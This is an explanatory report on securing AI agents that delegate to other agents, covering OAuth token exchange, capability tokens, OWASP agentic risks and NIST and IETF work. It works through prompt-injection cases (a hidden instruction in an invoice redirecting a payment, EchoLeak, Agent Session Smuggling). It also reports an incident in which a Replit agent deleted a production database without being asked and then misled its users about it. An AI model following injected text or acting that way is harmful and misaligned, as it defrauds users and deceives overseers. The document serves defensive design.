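# Security controls for AI agents that delegate to other agents: identity, permissions, output checks and shutdown

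## What changes when one agent hands work to another

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, that chooses and carries out actions to complete a task. Organisations that use agents give them an identity, limit their permissions, check their output and keep a way to switch them off. Most of these security controls come from older software, and engineers designed most of them for one agent and one user. Many systems now consist of several agents that pass work among themselves, so the controls have to work across programs that exchange instructions in ordinary language and sometimes belong to different companies. It is still unclear how well they work. The evidence dates mostly from 2025 and 2026, much of it consists of preprints, and some of it comes from companies that sell the controls.

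### Agents, harnesses and hand-offs

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, connects it to its instructions, its tools and an environment in which actions run. The environment and the controls around it have to isolate the agent from the machine it runs on. A harness does not do this by itself, as OpenAI points out in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams.

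The guide compares three ways of processing an approved invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and the supplier's record, and decides whether anything looks odd. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice, chooses among its tools and adapts when information is missing. The difference matters when something unexpected happens. In OpenAI's scenario, the agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract, and an employee would probably have asked someone first.

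Developers often split larger tasks between agents. An orchestrator divides up the task, and a sub-agent receives a part of it. A hand-off is any point at which one agent passes a task, message, result or credential to another. The delegation chain starts with the person who granted the authority and runs through every agent that received some of it.

Hand-offs commonly take one of two forms, which OpenAI compares in its developer documentation, *Orchestration and handoffs*. In the first, a managing agent calls a specialist as a tool. The manager sends a bounded request, gets a result and stays responsible for the final answer. In the second, the specialist takes over the conversation and by default sees everything that came before, according to OpenAI's *Handoffs* documentation. To pass on less, a developer has to set a filter, such as one that removes all tool calls from the history.

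A specialist agent that inherits the whole conversation also receives whatever strangers wrote in the documents the first agent read, and any password that appeared in a tool's reply. A specialist called as a tool sees only what the caller sends. This is safer because it limits what the specialist is exposed to, but the request may not show which parts came from the user and which came from a stranger's document.

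Two open protocols standardise these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, links applications built on language models to external tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one independent agent delegate work to another. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant's agent that reads the kitchen inventory through MCP and then asks suppliers' agents for quotes through A2A. Each supplier's agent can publish an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, address and security requirements. The restaurant's agent sends the supplier's agent a task and follows the task's progress.

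A client using A2A cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). This makes it easy to connect agents from different companies, but a company that delegates through A2A may not know how many further agents work under the one it delegated to.

### Maria's invoice

Suppose Maria, in a company's accounts department, asks an orchestrator to pay an invoice that her manager has approved. The orchestrator delegates two jobs. A reading agent opens the document and returns the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. A payment agent, which has access to the company's bank, makes the transfer. But someone has tampered with the invoice by adding a line, in white type on a white background, saying that the supplier has changed banks, that the money should go to a new account, and that the finance department has already approved the change.

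The hidden line is a prompt injection, which is text in a document, tool result or message that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on threats to agents, separates direct injections, which override the developer's standing instructions to the model, from indirect ones, which arrive through outside sources. The injection in Maria's invoice is indirect. Injections work because the model receives both instructions and data as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. One example in the slides is a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends a company an email with a hidden request for the full conversation and earlier attachments. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot sends that material out, using the employee's permissions.

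An injection into a single agent can do only what that agent's permissions allow. In Maria's case, the reading agent cannot pay anyone, but it returns the attacker's account number with a note that finance has approved the change. The orchestrator copies both into a request to the payment agent, which has never seen the invoice. Because the request is well-formed and comes from its own orchestrator, the payment agent pays, without anyone having stolen a password or any agent having exceeded its permissions.

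### The confused deputy

This kind of failure is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing file. A customer learned that file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for the directory, and the billing information was lost.

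A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy argues that this happened to the compiler in his example because it drew authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file.

The obvious patches did not work well. A check for the directory's name would have blocked legitimate requests, and a check for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, a token that identifies a resource and authorises its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply another for the debugging output. A customer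 with no right to overwrite the billing file would have no capability for it.

The payment agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It has its own authority to pay, and it acts on a request that a stranger partly wrote. Something like Hardy's solution would help. If Maria's approval produced a credential that was good only for this amount and the account already on the supplier's record, the bank would refuse the altered payment.

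The analogy is limited because Hardy's compiler would use the right capability for each file as its programmer had specified, whereas an agent chooses by interpreting text. If the payment agent held credentials for two hundred suppliers, a persuasive message could still lead it to use the wrong one.

### Four controls and their assumptions

Identity is the name under which an agent acts. OpenAI recommends that an agent's identity be distinct from any employee's and link the running software, the task and the person who started it. A workload identity is a cryptographic identity that belongs to running software rather than to a person. Without one, agents tend to use a person's login, and the logs then cannot show whether the person or the agent acted. Auth0 calls this an "attribution gap" in *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026). Auth0 sells identity software, so it has a commercial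 interest in this diagnosis, but OpenAI's guide makes much the same point.

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. OpenAI wants an agent's permissions to be tied to its task, with credentials that expire soon and work only for a particular resource and action. The corresponding rule for delegation is attenuation, which means that at each hand-off an agent may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it.

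An output check reviews an agent's result or proposed action before it takes effect. The reviewer may be a person or a judge, which is a model or program that does the reviewing. OpenAI distinguishes advisory checks from enforced ones. A reviewing model is advisory when it notices something ambiguous and recommends that a person look at it. Enforced checks use an enforcement point, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses each action and can therefore block one, such as a payment. OpenAI advises against ever relying on advisory checks alone for effects that must not occur automatically.

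Stopping even one agent can require both ending its task and revoking the authority it has already been granted. Ending the task may leave a credential valid at another service, and revocation does not halt work in progress. OpenAI therefore treats the two as separate operations and wants responders to be able to do both. A kill switch combines them. A fleet-wide kill switch reaches all the agents that an organisation runs and all the agents that those agents started.

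| Control | What it assumes | What happens with Maria's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent that acts is the one the user instructed, so its name leads back to her. | The bank sees the payment agent. Its records show neither Maria nor the reading agent whose message changed the account. |
| Least privilege | An agent can do no more harm than its own permissions allow. | The reading agent has no access to money, but its text steers an agent that does. |
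| Output check | The errors that matter show up in the final result. | "Invoice paid" looks correct. The false account number passed between agents earlier on. |
| Stop control | Ending one process ends the work. | Maria stops the orchestrator, but the payment agent keeps running with a credential it already holds. |

The second row affects how a security team should assess an agent. OpenAI uses the term blast radius for the harm an agent can still do after all enforced controls have applied. Once another agent acts on the reading agent's reports, the reading agent's blast radius includes a bank transfer. A team that looked at the reading agent alone would miss this and conclude that it could at worst misreport a document.

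These failures are preventable. A payment system that refused any account missing from the supplier register would have stopped the attack without interpreting the invoice. A limit on the amount, the control OpenAI mentions for payments, would not have helped, because the amount was correct. OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent, because splitting a task too early creates more prompts and more places where someone has to approve something, but it accepts isolating capabilities as a good reason to split. In Maria's system, for example, the agent that reads strangers' documents cannot move money.

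That benefit lasts only as long as the payment agent treats the reading agent's findings as information and not as permission. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, takes this view in its *Design principles*, which put messages between agents in the same untrusted category as user input. Parent agents face this danger as well as sub-agents. The identity company Okta describes a vulnerability from November 2025, Agent Session Smuggling, in which a sub-agent hid a stock trade inside a routine reply and the parent agent executed it.

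### OWASP's names for the risks between agents

Security teams have begun to share terms for these problems, many of them from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose ranked lists of software weaknesses many companies use as checklists. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced a list for agents in December 2025. Prompt injection falls mostly under its first category, agent goal hijack. Four of the other nine categories relate most directly to hand-offs.

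Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03 in OWASP's numbering) covers agents that end up with more authority than they should have. In Sotiropoulos' example, a coding assistant holds a powerful credential for GitHub, the code-hosting service. During a hand-off, the credential leaks to an orchestrating agent with fewer privileges. An attacker then sends that agent a request, and it uses the leaked credential to delete a private repository or make it public. In this example the credential passes between agents, whereas in Maria's case only a message does. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a vendor's summary, lists both variants under this category: a manager agent that gives its full access to a worker with a narrow task, and a low-privilege agent that relays valid-looking instructions to a more powerful one. According to Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, OWASP's recommended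 remedies include permissions that expire when the task ends, separate identities for agents and a fresh authorisation for every action.

Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) concerns messages that an attacker can forge, alter or replay. An attacker might copy a legitimate A2A agent's descriptor and use it to register a fake agent, so that other agents send their coordination messages to the fake one. Cryptography deals with much of this. A2A supports signed Agent Cards, and Auth0 recommends that agents verify each other's certificates before communicating. But in Maria's system, the money would still go to the wrong account even if every signature were valid, because the reading agent is genuine and its message arrived intact. Sotiropoulos' definition of ASI07 also covers a lack of "semantic validation", a check on what a message means, which signatures cannot provide.

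Cascading failures (ASI08) can happen without an attacker. Sotiropoulos describes a detection agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. Other defence agents trust the alert and run their automated procedures, which shut down the company's own systems. Auth0 concedes that an identity provider cannot prevent such a cascade and can only limit the damage by withdrawing the credentials of the agents involved. This admission deserves some weight because it runs against Auth0's commercial interest.

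Rogue agents (ASI10) are compromised or misaligned agents that depart from their intended purpose and may collude or copy themselves. The standard example is an agent at Replit, which makes coding tools. The agent deleted a production database during a maintenance task nobody had assigned, then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the risks on their list are not theoretical, and their announcement names a real incident or a demonstrated exploit for six of the ten categories. Of the four categories above, only rogue agents has one, and the Replit case involved a single agent. The examples Sotiropoulos gives for the other three are illustrative scenarios. When OWASP published the list, it had a plausible account of what could go wrong between agents, but its announcement offered very little evidence of how often it did.

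## Passing a user's authority down a chain: OAuth token exchange

When the payment agent in Maria's company contacts the bank, the bank needs to know whose authority the agent is using. Web services commonly use the OAuth 2.0 framework to record that a program is acting for a person, and most proposals for agents build on it. For example, OAuth lets a calendar app read someone's calendar without her password. She signs in at an authorization server and approves a particular kind of access. The server then gives the app an access token, a string of text that the app sends to the calendar service with each request.

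That arrangement suits one app and one user. A chain of agents also needs a way to trade one token for another at each hand-off. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) defines one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 8693. The standard predates agents like Maria's by several years, and its examples concern ordinary web services that call other services.

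### Acting as Maria or acting for Maria

The crudest way for an orchestrator to give a sub-agent Maria's authority is to hand over her token. When the sub-agent uses it, the request appears to the bank to come from Maria. The standard includes a more controlled version, called impersonation, in which the authorization server issues a new token that still names only Maria. The server can limit this token to one service, a few minutes or a single use. Within those limits, the bank cannot distinguish whoever holds the token from Maria.

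In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity. The token names both Maria, whose rights are being used, and the agent using them. The bank can then tell Maria's own payments from those her agents made, and the company can block an agent without locking Maria out.

Jones supports both impersonation and delegation and leaves the choice to each deployment. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper prepared for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, argues that agents should use delegation instead of impersonation, because nobody is clearly accountable when an agent looks exactly like its user. Current practice falls short of this. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of about eighty sources, cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% run them on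 shared API keys, which are fixed passwords for programs. A shared key is worse for accountability than impersonation because it does not identify the user.

### Two exchanges for one invoice

Suppose Maria's company runs its own authorization server. Maria signs in and allows the orchestrator to arrange a payment. The server issues a token containing labelled fields called claims. The "sub" (subject) claim contains Maria's name. The server can add a "may_act" claim, which identifies the orchestrator as eligible to act for her.

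The orchestrator now wants to call the payment agent. It sends the authorization server a request that contains:

- a subject token, which represents the person whose authority is in use (here, the token from Maria's sign-in)
- an actor token, which represents the party that will use the authority (here, the orchestrator's own credential)
- an audience, which is the service where the new token should work (here, the payment agent)
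- a scope, which is the permission it wants (here, to create a payment).

If the orchestrator left out the actor token, the result could only be impersonation. The server should also authenticate whoever sends the request. The standard makes this optional, but Jones warns that without it, anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for other tokens.

The server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy. If the policy allows the request, the server can issue a token whose "sub" claim identifies Maria and whose "act" (actor) claim identifies the orchestrator. Supplying an actor token does not guarantee that the new token will name both parties, because that also depends on the policy.

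The payment agent receives this token along with the orchestrator's request. It should not forward the token to the bank, because the token's audience is the payment agent. It therefore asks for an exchange of its own, with the token it received as the subject token, its own credential as the actor token and the bank as the audience. The server sends back a token with roughly these contents:

```json
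{
  "sub": "maria@company.example",
  "aud": "https://bank.example",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1790000060,
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator"
    }
  }
}
```

The "aud" claim is the audience, and "exp" is when the token expires. The outer "act" names the current actor, the payment agent, and the "act" nested inside it names the orchestrator, which acted earlier. If the payment agent passed the job to another agent, that agent's name would go in the outer "act" and the existing names would move one level deeper.

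An agent that asks for several scopes at several services in one exchange requests every combination, so two scopes at three services amount to six permissions, which may be more than it needs. Jones advises restraint, partly because servers are more likely to refuse broad requests. The standard also has no rule that authority must shrink at each exchange. A server may issue a narrower token, but this depends on the company's policy. Some capability tokens build the rule into the credential itself.

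The exchange also leaves the old tokens valid and does not firmly link them to the new one, so revoking Maria's original token may not cancel the one at the bank.

### Why earlier agents do not affect access

Under RFC 8693, the bank must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a payment. The RFC describes earlier actors, whose names are nested in the token, as "informational only", so the bank can't refuse a payment because it distrusts one of them. It can take into account that the authority is Maria's and that the payment agent is using it, but the orchestrator's name is included only as a record.

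The standard does not give a reason, but it may be that the bank cannot check the history. McGuinness points out in *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a proposed extension, that a recipient who sees a list of earlier actors still depends on the latest token's issuer to have preserved it faithfully. A rule based on the list would therefore be only as reliable as that issuer.

The authorization server can refuse any exchange. When the payment agent requests a token for the bank, the server can identify the orchestrator as the most recent actor and the payment agent as the next one. But it evaluates one link at a time, and the standard has no step for approving the whole chain.

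The record has a more serious gap in the case of Maria's tampered invoice, because it doesn't include the reading agent. The "act" claim records only how authority moved, and the reading agent passed on only text. An investigator starting from the bank's token could trace the payment back to the orchestrator and Maria, which is much better than finding only the payment agent's name. But the investigator would need the orchestrator's own logs to find the reading agent.

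*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an IETF draft (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), requires logs to include the agent, the user, the resource, the requested action, the decision and an identifier that connects related events. This required minimum omits earlier agents. The draft does recommend that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of a task, including intermediate calls, so they can recover what the token leaves out if every agent along the way keeps usable logs.

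### Making a stolen token useless

Ordinary OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, so a service accepts them from anyone who presents them. An agent's token can leak through a log file, a crash report or a tool's reply. Token theft also affects software other than agents, and in September 2026 the US standards agency NIST finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

Audience restriction and short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. If the token from Maria's payment leaks, any other service that checks the audience will reject it. In one of Jones's examples, the token for a backend service is valid for one minute, so a thief who finds it in a log that evening can't use it. A thief who gets Maria's token before it expires can still use it at the bank.

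Binding the token to a cryptographic key deals with the quick thief. The agent has a private key that it never sends to anyone, and it must prove possession of the key whenever it uses the token. Two methods are common:

- **Mutual TLS.** The agent and the bank each present a certificate when they open an encrypted connection, and the bank checks that the token belongs to the agent's certificate. Kasselman and colleagues note that this breaks down when a proxy or gateway ends one encrypted connection and opens another, because the bank then sees the proxy's connection.
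- **DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession).** The agent signs a short statement about each request, including its method and address, and sends the statement with the token. Because the proof travels with the request, it does not depend on one unbroken connection.

The IETF draft describes a similar proof for running software, in which the signed statement also contains an expiry time and a unique identifier. Someone who copies both the token and the statement could still try to replay them during the short period they are valid, so recipients need to check whether they have seen the identifier before.

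The agent gets its key through workload identity. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) gives each workload an identifier written as an address, such as spiffe://company.example/payment-agent. Before issuing a credential, a provisioning system gathers evidence about the workload, such as the platform it runs on and how it was configured, and checks it against local policy. If the workload passes, the system issues a short-lived credential and renews it automatically with fresh keys, so nobody has to store a permanent password for the payment agent.

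Kasselman and colleagues add an agent-specific rule that the language model must never have access to the credentials. In practice, the harness would hold them and attach them to requests. A prompt injection could still cause the model to request a payment, but not to reveal the key, because the key would never be in the model's input.

These measures address theft, but nothing was stolen in Maria's case. Otsuka and colleagues argue more generally that workload identity authenticates the container and not its content. It can prove that a trusted program is connected but can't guarantee what the program will do next.

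Transaction tokens come closer to addressing the problem. A service exchanges the access token it receives for one tied to a single transaction and its details, such as the amount, and passes only that new token among its internal components. Kasselman and colleagues consider a thief who finds an access token in a log and uses it to start a payment for a larger amount. A transaction token would not work with the changed amount.

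For Maria's invoice, the protection would depend on when the company's server issued the token. If the server tied the token to the supplier's registered account when Maria approved the payment, the altered account number would not match. If the server issued the token after the orchestrator had copied the number from the reading agent, the token would be tied to the attacker's account.

### What an agent's name refers to

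A token that names "payment-agent" doesn't specify exactly what the name refers to. OpenAI's August 2026 guide for company security teams distinguishes the software, runtime, task and session as parts of an agent's identity. In Maria's company, the software might be the version of the payment agent that the security team approved. The runtime is the copy running on a particular machine, the task is this invoice, and the session is the period of work in which the agent handles it.

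Otsuka and colleagues divide the subject a little differently, into the model, the configured agent, the running workload and the delegated authority. They note that a company may run thousands of copies of one configuration at once. When something goes wrong, blocking one running copy leaves the others at work, while blocking the software stops all invoice processing in the company. A SPIFFE credential can identify the copy, but showing that it was handling Maria's invoice would also require the task's identifier.

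*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) proposes that users issue their agents a signed delegation credential that extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the sign-in standard built on OAuth. A service that receives the credential should be able to verify that the caller is an AI agent, acts for a specific person and has permission for the action. RFC 8693 covers the person and the permission, but its actor need not be an AI agent. In several of the RFC's examples, the actor is a human administrator.

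The credential could also describe the agent's limitations. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs into a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's whole record, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent can only process text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a stock caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have flagged the video for a person to review. This is a sensible use of the idea, but it works only if someone has declared the limitation accurately and the portal has a rule for handling it.

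In another of their examples, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent process a claim together. Each needs to verify which organisation the other represents, since an impostor could submit false claims in the hospital's name. The token in Maria's payment identifies the agent to the bank, but the agent needs some other proof, such as the bank's certificate, that it is talking to the bank.

Tobin South also worked on the OpenID Foundation's October 2025 paper, as lead editor, and it is more cautious about how far existing standards reach. South judges that OAuth works well inside one trust domain, such as a single company with one authorization server, when the agent works while the user waits. It may fall short when agents cross between organisations, work unattended for a long time or serve several users with different permissions. South found no clear mechanism for reducing the scope at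 each step when agents start sub-agents.

An agent may authenticate properly to an MCP server, the program that offers it a tool, but the server then has to authenticate to the service behind the tool, such as GitHub. South reports that this second step often relies on custom code. The record of who delegated what may therefore end at the MCP server and not cover the action taken on the service.

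Asking the user at each step would solve some of this, but people who face thousands of approval requests will start to approve them by reflex, as the paper also warns. Kasselman and colleagues want the authorization server to record the approval, for instance after sending a notification to the user's phone, and do not accept a click in the agent's own window as authorisation. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this method can keep up with the number of requests agents make. The IETF draft acknowledges that the method works poorly when an agent needs approval in the middle of a task.

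### Where the IETF and NIST stand

The IETF draft describes how to combine existing standards and introduces no new protocol. Its first version, from March 2026, had authors from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler and Ping Identity, and authors from OpenAI and Okta had joined by July. The draft uses the term Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) for the full set of functions a company needs, from identifiers and credentials to monitoring and compliance. It leaves out some difficult matters, including how to translate a task in ordinary language into a list of permissions.

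By 9 September 2026 the IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a version under the group's own name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document, but does not make it a standard. The July version's intended status was only informational.

Otsuka and colleagues complained in April that the draft's security sections were still unwritten. The July version has a security section, but it mostly refers readers to the security advice in the standards that the draft combines.

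*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal by an Anthropic employee, adapts the AIMS draft to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform gives each agent an identifier that it never reuses for another agent, and signs a statement containing that identifier. The agent exchanges the statement for an access token at the service's authorization server. The platform and the service establish trust once, so they do not have to register each agent separately.

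NIST started from the same premise. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) outlined a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. In a later post drawing on the public comments, NIST argued that many of the problems were decades old and that companies would do better to build on established identity practice than to abandon it in the rush to deploy agents.

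*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October 2026, sets out NIST's principles for these systems. There are ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent has an accountable identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it, and its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. The principles also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. According to NIST, stopping a confused deputy requires several of the principles together, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

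NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide. On the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) still describes the project as a potential one and asks for comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new term for AI.) A company that wants to deploy agents now has a good list of parts and principles from the two bodies, but neither has finished a guide to putting them together.

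### Tracing a request across several companies

Otsuka and colleagues state that nobody has deployed a standard for verifying a delegation chain with several hops. In their comparison, they rate only the combined entry for WIMSE and SPIFFE as production-ready, and it covers identity but not authorisation. They rate OAuth "partial" because it handles one hop well but has no way to link several.

OAuth tokens have been able to record several hops since 2020 by nesting the "act" claim, and Maria's payment used it for two, so the criticism of OAuth is too strong if taken literally. Verifying those hops is harder than recording them, especially across companies.

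Suppose Maria's company hires an outside payment provider, whose own agent deals with the bank. The company's server issues the tokens up to the one the provider receives, and the provider's server issues the one the bank receives. That last token may list the company's payment agent and orchestrator as earlier actors, but the provider's server wrote the list, and the bank cannot tell whether it left out a name or invented one.

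Two proposals to extend OAuth describe the gap in similar terms. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, observe that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but lacks common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the path over successive exchanges. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to represent the actors across the different kinds of token that a chain may involve. RFC 8693 also leaves some details unspecified, such as whether a server should list an agent twice if the same agent performs two exchanges in a row, so two companies could follow the standard correctly and still produce histories that do not match.

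Kasselman and colleagues respond in the IETF draft that existing standards can be combined and profiled, which means agreeing on stricter rules for using them. For access across companies, they recommend identity chaining. The payment agent asks its own company's server to exchange its token for a signed authorization grant. It presents the grant to the provider's authorization server, which trusts the company's server and issues a token that works at the provider. The agent gets access without anyone sharing Maria's password, but the draft doesn't specify how to pass the list of earlier actors to the provider or prove that the list is complete.

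More specialised proposals try to supply one. Prasad and colleagues define six profiles, which differ in how much of the path a recipient sees and in whether the path is only declared or also verified. Partial disclosure would suit Maria's company, which may not want the bank to learn how it organises its agents. McGuinness proposes receipts, which are separately signed evidence of earlier hops. The bank could then check the company's receipt against the company's key without having to trust the provider.

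The survey's narrow claim holds here, because the proposals that would close the gap are drafts by individual authors. Its broader conclusion, that more engineering alone will not be enough and that agent identity needs foundational research, is harder to accept for tracing. Signed receipts use well-understood cryptography. They mostly lack an agreed format, servers at many companies that produce receipts in that format, and a way for the bank to know whose signatures to accept. Putting these in place will not be easy and may well take years, but it looks like ordinary standardisation work.

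The survey is more convincing about another gap it lists, verifying what an agent's instructions and actions are meant to achieve. Even a complete set of receipts for Maria's payment would show that the company, the provider and their agents had passed on her authority correctly, but not that the money was going to the right account.

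## Permissions that can only shrink: an authorization broker under attack

OAuth token exchange leaves it to each company's policy whether authority shrinks at a hand-off. Some credentials enforce attenuation themselves, whatever the policy.

### How a macaroon shrinks

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential of this kind. A macaroon resembles a web cookie but includes a list of restrictions, called caveats. A service accepts the macaroon only if the request satisfies every caveat.

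The construction relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short string, the signature. Without the key, nobody can work out the right signature for a message, and the signature does not reveal the key. The service that issues a macaroon starts with a root key that it never shares. It computes the first signature from the root key and an identifier. From then on, each signature serves as the key for the next one:

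```text
s0 = HMAC(root key, identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = create payment")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "payee = account on the supplier's record")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time before 15:00")
```

Suppose the bank gives the company's accounting software a macaroon for creating payments, with the signature s1. When Maria approves the invoice, the software adds the supplier's registered account as the only permitted payee and passes the result to the orchestrator. The orchestrator adds a deadline and passes it to the payment agent. The payment agent receives the identifier, the three caveats and s3, but none of the earlier signatures.

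When the payment request arrives, the bank recomputes the chain from its root key, compares the result with s3 and checks each caveat. The payment agent could add a fourth caveat, because it has s3, the key for the next step. It cannot remove the payee caveat, because the bank's calculation would then no longer produce s3. To compute a signature for the shorter list, the agent would need s1, which it never received and cannot work out from s3. Adding a second payee caveat with the attacker's account would not help either, since a payment would have to satisfy both, which is impossible.

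The deadline restricts only the payment agent and any agents it delegates to. The orchestrator still has s2, so it can pay after 15:00 or give s2 to another agent.

Anyone holding a macaroon can narrow it without contacting the bank, whereas token exchange needs a request to a server at every hand-off. A caveat can also require proof from another service. In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, the owner of a private image emails a link that works only for members of a group at an unrelated service. Each recipient gets a short-lived proof of membership from that service and presents it with the link. Maria's company could use the same method to require a fresh confirmation from its fraud-checking service before the bank pays.

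### Biscuit tokens and public keys

Only the bank can verify its macaroons. Verification requires the root key, and anyone with that key could also create unrestricted macaroons. This is awkward when several companies are involved, because an outside payment provider could not check a macaroon that Maria's company issued.

Biscuit, a newer token now developed as an Eclipse Foundation project, uses public-key signatures instead. *Crate biscuit_auth*, the reference library's documentation on docs.rs, explains that a Biscuit token consists of blocks. The issuer signs the first block with a private root key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the token. Each signature covers the block's content and the next block's public key, so a holder can append a block, but altering or removing one makes verification fail. The first block contains the rights, and later blocks can add checks.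 In the documentation's example, an added block restricts a token from reading and writing several files to reading one file, and increases its size from 249 to 385 bytes.

Public-key signatures are slower than HMACs. Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC and 458 for an RSA signature, an older kind than those Biscuit uses. The difference mattered for web services that handled huge numbers of requests, but it matters much less for an agent, which may wait seconds for its language model.

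Both kinds of token still depend on software that interprets the restrictions correctly. ArdurAI's *adr 017 biscuit attenuation narrowing semantics*, a design record from a small software project, describes a fault that a review found in April 2026. When an appended block contained its own list of allowed tools, the project's checker replaced the inherited list with the new one. Any holder can append a block, so one could have given itself access to tools that the original token did not allow, and every signature would still have been valid.

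### Assuming that the attacker controls the model

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, ask which controls would still work if an attacker had completely taken over an agent's model. They consider a system well governed only if such an agent cannot exceed the authority delegated to it, cannot use a credential stolen from another workload, and leaves a record that can be traced back to whoever delegated the authority. This standard does not depend on whether the model would resist a prompt injection.

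This assumption is demanding but sensible, because a model that refuses an injected instruction may still follow a reworded version. If the model decides which actions are permitted, an attacker who controls it can approve any action. Dantuluri and Sundi therefore require every action to pass through an enforcement point outside the model.

They consider four threats:

- **Confused deputy.** An attacker persuades an agent to use its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal.
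- **Token theft.** An attacker copies a credential and uses it elsewhere.
- **Privilege escalation.** Injected text leads an agent to request or use permissions that its task does not need.
- **Compromised sub-agent.** An attacker takes over a sub-agent that has more authority than its part of the task requires.

From these they derive eight requirements, which they use to assess agent frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build agents, and the authorization part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP):

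| Requirement | What it demands | MCP specification |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | Each agent's authority leads back to a person's grant. | Partial |
| Attenuation | A hand-off can narrow authority but not widen it. | Absent |
| Bound credentials | A token works only for the workload that received it. | Partial |
| Short lifetimes | Credentials expire soon after issue. | Provided |
| Key rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically. | Ratings conflict |
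| Revocation | Enforcement points soon learn of withdrawn authority. | Ratings conflict |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to a delegation chain. | Ratings conflict |
| Enforcement outside the model | Ordinary software decides what the agent may do. | Partial |

The conflicts arise because Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP twice, once among the frameworks and once among the standards, and the ratings differ. For example, they rate revocation as partial in one comparison and absent in the other.

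### What four common frameworks provide

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements in their default configurations, and Dantuluri and Sundi judged all three vulnerable to all four threats. MCP did slightly better because it requires each token to specify the server where it is valid. This partly protects against theft, since a stolen token will not work at other servers, but the specification does not protect against the other three threats.

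Only one of these four ratings is based on running the software. Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph (version 1.2.10) with a real workflow in which a script replaced the model and issued tool calls outside the agent's task. For CrewAI (1.15.13) and AutoGen (0.7.5), they inspected the code that executes tools, which is a reasonable way to find out whether a permission check exists. For MCP, they read the July 2026 version of the specification.

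None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, and a developer can add one, so the finding applies to deployments where nobody has. Dantuluri and Sundi cite an independent audit in which Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph and two other toolkits. By default, none of these toolkits checked the specific values in a model's tool call against the agent's permissions.

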